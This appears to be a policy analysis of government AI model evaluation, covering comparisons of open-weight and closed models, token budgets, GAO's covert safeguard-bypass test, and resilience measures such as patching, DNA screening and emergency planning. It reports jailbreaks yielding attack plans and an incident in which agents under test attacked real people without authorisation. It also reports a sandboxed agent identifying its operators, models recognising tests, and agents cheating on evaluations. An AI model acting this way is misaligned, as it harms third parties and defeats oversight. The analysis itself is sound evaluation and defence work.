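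Governments have had better access. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI access to models with no guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development.

Developers also benefit from flattering results, and they can get them without falsifying anything by choosing which tests to report. On the tests that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI had committed to a list of tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests were not public.

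Rival developers can agree to give each other access to their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results. A developer can therefore get some of this access, but only when its rival sees a benefit in giving it. OpenAI also acknowledged that an exact comparison was hard to do fairly because each company was more familiar with its own models.

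### What makes a comparison fair

If one model scores 60% and another 45%, the gap may come from the models or from differences in testing. To rule out the second explanation, testers have to give both models the same tasks, elicitation effort, computing budget and level of access.

The tasks should be new to both models. On a well-known public test of software repairs, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek's model saw answers to the public test during training, or because it is worse at rewriting programs than at repairing them. Only an unpublished test can rule out that a model has already seen the answers. In July 2026, NIST began a wider programme of this kind, using what it calls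 a sequestered testbed. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the programme would grade models on exclusive data.

Equal elicitation can require different prompts for different models. For mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without it, the scores were 5% to 10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model properly.

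Equal access is harder to arrange because open-weight and closed models come with different protections. To measure what models could do, CAISI used versions of the American models with their external filters switched off, but left every model's trained refusals in place. To measure safeguards, it switched the filters back on and tested what the public would encounter. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who downloaded the model might. Z.ai's own service may be safer, and CAISI warns that testing it could give different results.

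Even careful testers can get different scores for the same model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in a joint assessment with UK AISI the same month. That difference is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the next Chinese model the institutes tested. When UK AISI described a joint exercise with other governments' institutes, it noted earlier findings that small changes in method can have a large effect on results.

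### How a computing cap changes the score

An AI agent works through a task by reading and writing tokens, which are short pieces of text. Tokens cost money, so testers limit how many an agent can use and record a failure if it reaches the limit. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how much results depend on that limit.

The institute measured how long a cyber task models can complete 80% of the time, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. It also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

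| Measurement | With a small budget | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Task length for the leading models | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million |
| Task length for one recent frontier model | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| Completing The Last Ones | No model succeeded below 30 million | Some models succeeded |

The effect extends beyond hacking to software engineering, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved test results by about 25%. But on a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

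A low cap also hides differences between models, because newer models make better use of a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and warned that a low score at a single tight budget may reflect the test's design. The evaluator METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a plain score is fine if a larger budget hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure must account for the budget.

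A cap on tokens need not distort estimates of how many months one model is behind another, which officials often ask for. A larger budget can widen the measured gap between models, but it can also make progress look faster, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that with a small budget, the leading models' task length doubles every 5 months and a rival is one doubling, or 5 months, behind. With a large budget, progress might look 60% faster, so that task length doubles every 3.1 months, and the rival might be 1.6 doublings behind, which is still 5 months. These gaps are invented, but UK AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

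Testers also count tokens differently, so their limits need to be converted before they can be compared. CAISI's limit for some tests of GLM-5.2 was 1 million "weighted" tokens, compared with UK AISI's 50 million. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and CAISI gives new reading 23% of the weight of writing, and rereading 2%. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 different ones and, with all the rereading, takes in 20 million. CAISI would count 546,000 tokens (100,000 + 23% of 200,000 + 2% of 20 million), while a simple total would be 20.1 million.

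The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts on different models. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

CAISI combines results from many tests with a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability score and each task as an exam question with a difficulty score, then finds the scores that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. On its scale, the odds of success are:

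odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an ability score of 800, Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI uses these scores to measure a model's lag by finding when American models first reached the same level.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, but a tester who cared mainly about mathematics would find a much shorter lag.

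UK AISI compared open-weight and closed models only on cyber abilities. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs at The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

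| Model | Tester | Lag across subjects | Lag on cyber tests | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months | No estimate | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Not tested | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months | About 4 months | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Not tested | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes used different cyber tasks, but both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same matches between models when it used a larger set of short tasks and raised the token limit to 50 million, so the limit probably doesn't explain the result.

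The headline range of 4 to 7 months doesn't fit every result. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. The older figure of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly overstate their lag. The gap has probably narrowed, but two models are not enough to establish how quickly. Neither open-weight model had matched the jump in cyber ability that UK AISI saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

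The institutes soon made another comparison with a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in time to warn defenders before anyone could download the model. Assessing K3 this early limited the testing. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a few tests, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

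On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting these tasks.

K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The two best American models finished it six and seven times. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks would be harder to attack, because The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

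### The GAO's undercover test

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It released the results in November. Its testers used the public platforms with the companies' safeguards running, and the platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. GAO therefore had the lowest level of access, without models whose safeguards had been reduced.

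According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the testers bypassed the safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan from every platform in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved an explosive and two targeted the electricity grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO thinks the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. An uplift study would better measure the time saved.

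GAO's test can't be used to rank the four companies. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random and labelled the results with letters instead of names, so two platforms never faced the scenario that the other two did. The test does support the conclusion that none of the four most widely used platforms resisted people using well-known tricks.

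Secrecy let GAO see how the companies treated someone they took for a customer, whereas a developer that lends a model to UK AISI knows that testing is under way. Private testers can also open accounts under false names, but they could get into legal trouble for asking for attack plans and then checking whether the plans would work. A government auditor could much more easily defend this as part of its job.

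### What private comparisons already cover

Some private tests let models use more computing power than government tests do. UK AISI's report on computing budgets cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens on it, ten times UK AISI's limit for The Last Ones.

Private testers can evaluate open-weight models without anyone's permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described one evaluation of GLM-5.2 that put it only a few months behind the leading models in ability but much further behind in safety. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws.

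CAISI disagreed, scoring GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench against 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Both findings may be right, because finding a flaw is different from building a working attack on it. Access may also matter, because CAISI had versions of the American models with the filters off. If the companies used the public versions, refusals could have lowered those models' scores.

Private evaluators now have deeper access to some developers than governments usually get. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff such access, and in November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. METR now works inside both companies, so it is a serious alternative to governments for comparing their models. But it would probably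 need permission from both to publish a direct comparison of their unreleased models.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) objects that the developer controls the terms of an evaluation whether it invites or pays the evaluator, and reports that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. The objection is fair, and it also applies to UK AISI and CAISI, which need an invitation to test a closed model before release. However, a government institute doesn't need the developer's business, so it can survive if a company stops inviting it.

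Governments therefore add most when a single institute compares several companies' closed models with the filters off, using tests that none of the companies has seen. METR may come to do this too, but it can't use classified information to choose the tests. Other organizations can test open-weight models and public products just as well as governments can, so an institute with a few dozen staff should put comparisons of closed models first and leave more of the routine benchmarks to others.

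Governments also depend on developers more than it seems when they test open-weight models. To estimate how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind American models, CAISI had to compare it with them, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to help switch off their models' filters. If they had refused, CAISI could still have measured GLM-5.2, but its estimate of the lag would have been worse.

### Do governments favour their own companies?

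CAISI has a conflict of interest, because its job is both to test American companies' models and to defend those companies against foreign regulation. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates".

The results behind that statement are reported more carefully, and some of the gaps are too large to be explained by how they were presented. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

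The finding on price was weaker. CAISI said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on one American model that cost 35% less on average. In May 2026, however, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. Its decision to publish that result is evidence that it was not only trying to promote American products.

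The choice of what to measure is a better reason for suspicion. CAISI gives models a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Buyers may well want to know this, but the evaluation has no matching score for the American government's talking points, so it can detect only Chinese propaganda.

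CAISI's summaries can also understate a model's results. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Kimi matched the DeepSeek model on one cyber test, but scored 50.5% on the other, up from the DeepSeek model's 36.7%. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi beat every other model in the comparison, including GPT-5.

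However, CAISI reported that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, and that it was probably safer from hijacking than other open-weight models. UK AISI's separate cyber tests of the model support CAISI's estimate of its ability. Britain is an American ally and the home of Google DeepMind, so it isn't neutral either, but it would gain little by repeating an American mistake. CAISI's numbers are probably more trustworthy than the statements politicians attach to them.

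Bias could still affect which models get a public evaluation. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and the UK jointly published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But CAISI's best-known public evaluations have all been of Chinese models, using American ones for comparison. It may be just as blunt with American developers in private. An equally detailed public comparison of American models, including their weaknesses, would be the best answer to the charge of favouritism.

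### When a government test goes wrong

In July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI itself disclosed the incident and said no harm resulted.

UK AISI had some warning that its test environments leaked information. Its *Updates on AISI's work* records an April 2026 experiment in which an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. An agent that can learn this much about the people running a test needs strict limits on what it can access.

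On 1 October UK AISI described security changes to its frontier evaluations and acknowledged that more work remained. It followed on 23 October with an investigation into why the model had acted as it did. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. This is a good reason to rely on technical barriers rather than instructions.

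The incident weakens the case for government testing more than an ordinary accident would, because governments add most in tests with the safeguards off, and those tests are also the most dangerous to run badly. It gives developers a sound reason to demand proof of containment before they hand over another such model. But developers and private evaluators run similar tests, so moving the work out of government would not remove the danger. A government institute should have to meet the same containment standard as anyone else, and someone outside the institute should check that it does.

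In September, UK AISI also simulated the kind of behaviour seen in the incident with OpenAI models, which Anthropic could not easily have done alone. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. UK AISI's scores have a related problem, since it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To compare models fairly, its staff have to read what the agents did as well as count how often they succeeded.

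## Planning for society's resilience

A hacking ability that only the best closed models have today will probably appear in freely downloadable models within months. In 2026, UK AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, and testing does little to lengthen it. Resilience planners therefore assume that some harmful capability will reach hostile or careless users. They work on the ability of institutions, infrastructure and the public to withstand the harm and recover from it.

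Resilience measures change things outside the model, unlike model safety measures, which change the model or limit who can use it. A filter may stop a criminal from getting a model's help with a cyberattack on a hospital. If the filter fails, the harm depends on whether the hospital has fixed the software flaw the attack uses, and whether its staff can treat patients while the computers are down.

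### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of work adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. One of its main arguments is that training keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can monitor a few developers, but it can't supervise everyone who can afford to train what was a frontier model a decade earlier.

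"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path from an AI capability to its harms into five stages: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers' safeguards act on the first two stages, and societal adaptation acts on the other three.

Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details or punishing people who get caught. If the criminal tries anyway, defence makes the attempt more likely to fail, through staff training or by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. If the files are stolen, remedy limits the damage. For example, the company might have put false documents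 among the real ones, so that a hostile state that bought the files couldn't rely on them.

The same steps apply to the two dangers that testers worry about most:

| Step | Cyberattack on a hospital | Engineered disease | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Find and prosecute ransomware gangs | Refuse suspicious orders for DNA | Police, courts, DNA companies |
| Defend | Fix software flaws, separate the networks | Improve ventilation, vaccinate people at risk | Hospitals, software makers, health agencies |
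| Remedy | Switch to paper records, send patients elsewhere | Detect the outbreak, treat the sick, trace contacts | Hospitals, emergency planners, health agencies |

AI developers hardly appear in the last column. They can help with some of these jobs, especially fixing software, but they don't run any of the institutions.

Bernardi and colleagues use the word "resilience" only for a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means spotting a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They offer their examples as illustrations and do not claim that any particular measure is worth its cost. They also warn that adaptation can be slow, since decades passed between the discovery that smoking was dangerous and serious measures against it.

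### Why companies do too little of it

A company that pays for resilience gets only a small part of the benefit. In a hypothetical example, backup systems for a region's hospitals cost £10 million and would prevent £50 million of expected losses from AI-assisted attacks. One developer's model accounts for a fifth of the risk, and courts would make the developer pay for a tenth of the damage its model contributed to. The developer would save only £1 million by spending £10 million, so neither it nor its rivals would fund the systems. A government that counts the whole £50 million should fund them. The same problem arises with any protection that covers people who didn't pay for it.

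Developers also lack the authority to close an airport or order a power station to isolate its controls. Governments don't own every hospital and grid either, particularly in the United States, but they can regulate them, pay them and, in an emergency, give them orders.

Even so, developers do a good deal of defensive work in cyber security. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes a scanner that looks for flaws in open-source software, meaning software that anyone can use and modify. Maintainers who sign up get model-written reports that no person has reviewed. Anthropic also began working with 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems. Some developers have delayed the wide release of their most advanced models so that selected partners could fix flaws first, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *White House launches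 AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

These efforts help others, but they also show customers what the models can do. A developer has much less reason to pay for vaccine stockpiles or a hospital's paper forms. Governments therefore probably have the greatest comparative advantage in the parts of resilience that don't involve a model.

### Orders to fix software

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models before release and also dealt at length with cyber defence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the cyber security agency CISA 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian federal agencies. It also required CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security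 tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

CISA took only eight days to produce the main directive. On 10 June, CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the change to AI, which increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time before attackers use them.

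Agencies have to rank each flaw by whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much technical damage it would do (FedRAMP, 2026). The worst flaws get a deadline of three days. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, set the same date for cloud suppliers to adopt matching rules. Nobody can yet judge how well agencies will meet the deadlines.

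A developer could not have issued the directive, but CISA can give such orders only to federal civilian agencies. It can require the Department of Agriculture to repair a server within three days, but it can only encourage a private hospital to do the same.

Small hospitals and utilities may need money more than encouragement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the extra tools and services.

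### The clearinghouse

AI tools now find so many software flaws that sorting them takes a lot of work. Two companies may use their models to find the same flaw and each report it to the same volunteer, along with several flaws that don't exist. The June order therefore directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to prevent duplicate scanning, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first.

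Ranking software flaws by how likely attackers are to use them can help more than adding engineers. Suppose AI tools report 500 flaws in a bank's software in a month, the bank can fix 100, and attackers will eventually use 5. Engineers who choose at random will fix one of those 5 on average. If a ranking puts 4 of the 5 among the first 100, the same engineers will fix 4. A government should be good at this ranking because its intelligence agencies may know which flaws hostile groups are preparing to use.

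The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but the announcement gave no figures for how many it had received or helped to fix. Officials also declined to name the participating companies.

At first it was unclear who was in charge of Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as based in the Treasury, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day. By September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026)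 described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers.

Gold Eagle works inside VINCE, a platform that CISA already used. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the platform, where people who find a flaw can tell the software's maker in private. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* explains that Gold Eagle speeds up the first sorting of reports there. This is a sensible and fairly modest addition. Experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

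The Gold Eagle clearinghouse can't make anyone report or fix a security flaw. A company may be reluctant to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet, because a leak would help attackers. The NSA, which has its own uses for unfixed flaws, had a formal role in setting up the clearinghouse. At the launch, officials were still building a way to pass on reports of flaws without leaks. The Congressional Research Service says that a federal store of this information would attract hackers.

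The clearinghouse also depends on the developers. Weeks after the administration forced Anthropic to take its Mythos model offline, a senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws. The official also said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law was then due to expire on 30 September, and Congress evidently extended it only briefly.

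Wiley Rein mentions two similar projects. The Linux Foundation's aims to secure open-source software with AI, and California's, announced in August, aims to find flaws and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. The federal government's main advantages over them are its intelligence and its connections to every sector. Outsiders can't tell how much either advantage has helped, because they have no participants or results to examine.

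### What hurried repairs can break

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

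Patches change working software, and engineers in a hurry have less time to test them. If each rushed patch has a 1% chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for 10 patches and 63% for 100. CISA was therefore right to let agencies put off fixing low-risk flaws. The three-day deadline for the worst flaws still makes sense when attackers are already using them, but an agency needs a way to undo a bad patch quickly.

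One official's explanation of one outage shows that even an agency with exceptional technical skill can disrupt its own operations while defending its systems, though it can't establish how common this problem is. Planners who count only the attacks they prevent will recommend too much patching and too little preparation for operating without computers.

### Screening DNA and watching for disease

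Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Companies that make it to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

Screening gene synthesis orders costs money, and a company that does it can lose business to competitors that don't. An attacker needs only one lax supplier, or can split an order among several so that none sees enough to be suspicious. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened voluntarily since 2009, but only a government can require every company in its territory to do so.

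Governments have been slow to use that power. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. That July, the AI Action Plan again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The UK's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. At the start of 2026 neither country had a general law requiring DNA companies to screen orders, though Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to require it in the United States.

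A developer found one of the more worrying gaps in DNA screening. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through. Microsoft couldn't make every DNA company install the fix.

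Governments are better placed than AI developers to monitor disease because they already run public health systems. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has collected results from sewage testing across the country since 2020. With many viruses, infected people shed genetic material before they see a doctor, so testing sewage can give an early warning. Ordinary tests detect only the viruses they are designed to detect. A newer method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could detect an unknown virus. It costs more, though, and can miss a virus that is still rare.

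Health officials can detect a virus this way without knowing whether AI helped to make it. They can build the system without access to any developer's model, and it would also be useful in a natural epidemic. Few of the people doing this work would call it AI safety, but for these reasons it is one of the strongest cases for government work in the field.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

An emergency plan settles in advance who makes decisions, whom they call and what they can order. If an AI agent is breaking into one company's network from another company's computers, officials also need to know who can shut it down, how quickly, and what else would stop working.

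In the US, CISA ran two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through how they would handle a fictional attack involving AI. More than 50 specialists from government and industry took part in the first. CISA used lessons from both in the playbook it published in January 2025. The AI Action Plan later called for the government's response plans to cover AI incidents. The two exercises dealt with cyber security and did not show how the government would handle an emergency that spread to hospitals, banks and transport at once.

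In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when existing law isn't enough. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, a large pandemic rehearsal that should help whether a disease is natural or engineered. Plans for AI itself have been less definite. The 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that makes other dangers worse, and didn't describe a worst-case scenario for an AI emergency. That classification fits much of the risk, but it gives local hospitals and fire services little to rehearse.

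The UK made one useful change, perhaps by accident, when it moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The Cabinet Office coordinates the national response to emergencies, so the people who test what models can do now work in the same department as those who would coordinate the response to an AI emergency. Neither government seems to have published the results of a larger exercise on AI, so it is hard to say how ready either is.

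Emergency planners also need developers' help. If criminals are misusing a closed model, its developer can cut them off at once, but only if officials know whom to call at any hour and the company agrees to act. No developer can cut off access to an open-weight model that criminals are running themselves, so the plan has to rely on isolating victims' systems and keeping essential services going.

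### UK AISI's resilience programme

The AI Security Institute made societal resilience a research area in 2025. It says in its research agenda that nobody knows how resilient British society is to AI, or even how critical sectors are using it. The team plans to combine data on AI use with interviews, case studies and visits to organisations. It wants to track risks such as people relying too heavily on AI, many AI agents destabilising a market when they interact, and essential services failing because AI is built into their core systems.

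The institute has also funded others to do some of this work, awarding 20 grants through its systemic safety programme for research on risks that arise from how society uses AI. Grants are a good way to cover hospitals, energy and finance, where a small central team couldn't have all the necessary expertise.

A study of about 177,000 tools for AI agents shows that a government can learn a lot without a company's private data. Agents use these tools to do things outside the model, such as search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Many programmers publish their tools, so UK AISI was able to sort public collections of them by what they do and track how the mix changed. Most were for software development, and tools that let agents take actions, rather than only read or analyse information, made up a growing share of use. A financial regulator could watch the same collections for tools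 that move money.

Public collections of agent tools have gaps. A bank that builds tools for its own agents probably won't publish them, and even a popular tool may never have been used for anything important. A model's developer can see what its agents do with a tool, at least while they run on its service. The study is most useful as an early sign of where agents are heading, which planners need if they can't get the private records.

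In May 2026 UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Microsoft is a reasonable partner because it supplies software to much of the economy and can see how organisations adopt AI. The partnership also makes the institute partly reliant on a company whose products it may need to criticise. If the research found that hospitals depended too much on Microsoft's AI assistants, the institute would need to be free to publish that.

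Most of this programme is about identifying and assessing risks, the first step of the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe. A research institute can do the most at this step. Hospitals, regulators and emergency services have to carry out the later steps, and UK AISI can't order them to.

### Can planners start early enough?

Planners who first hear of a capability when a developer releases it may have too little time. Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking ability and a federal agency takes 180 days to prepare, the period CISA allowed for its directive. If an open-weight model matches the closed one 4 months after its release, the agency will be ready almost 2 months too late. If the lag is 7 months, it will have about a month to spare. Attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards won't need to wait for an open-weight model, and a law on DNA screening takes much longer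 than 180 days.

Earlier warning would help, and much of it has to come from developers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest reports on large training runs, tests before release, and staged releases that give a few users a model before everyone else. The voluntary review in the June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. That may be enough time to repair an important piece of software, but it is too short to rebuild a hospital network. When UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, defenders had four days before the planned release of its weights.

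The objection applies most to measures aimed at a particular ability, such as patching the flaws that a new model can find, and much less to measures that work whatever the cause. A hospital can practise working on paper without knowing which model an attacker will use, and sewage testing doesn't depend on a forecast of biological AI. Planners can also act on trends. In 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and its health counterpart ARPA-H were already paying for AI tools to protect infrastructure because they expected models to become able to find software flaws.

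Governments should start with the measures that take longest and need the least information from developers, and use early access to new models only for details they can't learn any other way. Backup systems and practised staff would also have helped in November 2026, when many people lost access to essential services even though there was no attack.

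## What governments still need from developers

Governments are better placed than AI developers to do some safety work, but they can't do all of it without developers' help. A weapons laboratory can't test an unreleased model until the developer supplies it, though a hospital can practise working on paper without the developer.

### The argument for specialising

The hope that governments can free themselves from developers by doing what they do best rests on a short argument:

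1. Some safety work relies on assets that only governments have, such as nuclear secrets, informants and public health systems.
2. A government body that concentrates on this work needs less from developers.
3. So concentrating on it makes the government less dependent on them.

The first premise is true but applies less widely than it might seem to, since the best public evidence on biology was produced without secret information. The second premise is much weaker, because having one rare resource doesn't remove the need for the others. The NNSA knows which answers about warheads are dangerous, but it still needs a model whose answers it can check.

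Ricardo's example of wine and cloth also counts against the second premise. Once Portugal makes only wine, it is better off than before, but it depends on England for all its cloth. Similarly, a government institute that gives up alignment experiments to concentrate on threat assessments has to rely on developers for those experiments.

The premise would be true of a government body that chose its work because the work required little from developers, but that body would make different choices from one guided by comparative advantage.

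### Six things a developer can withhold

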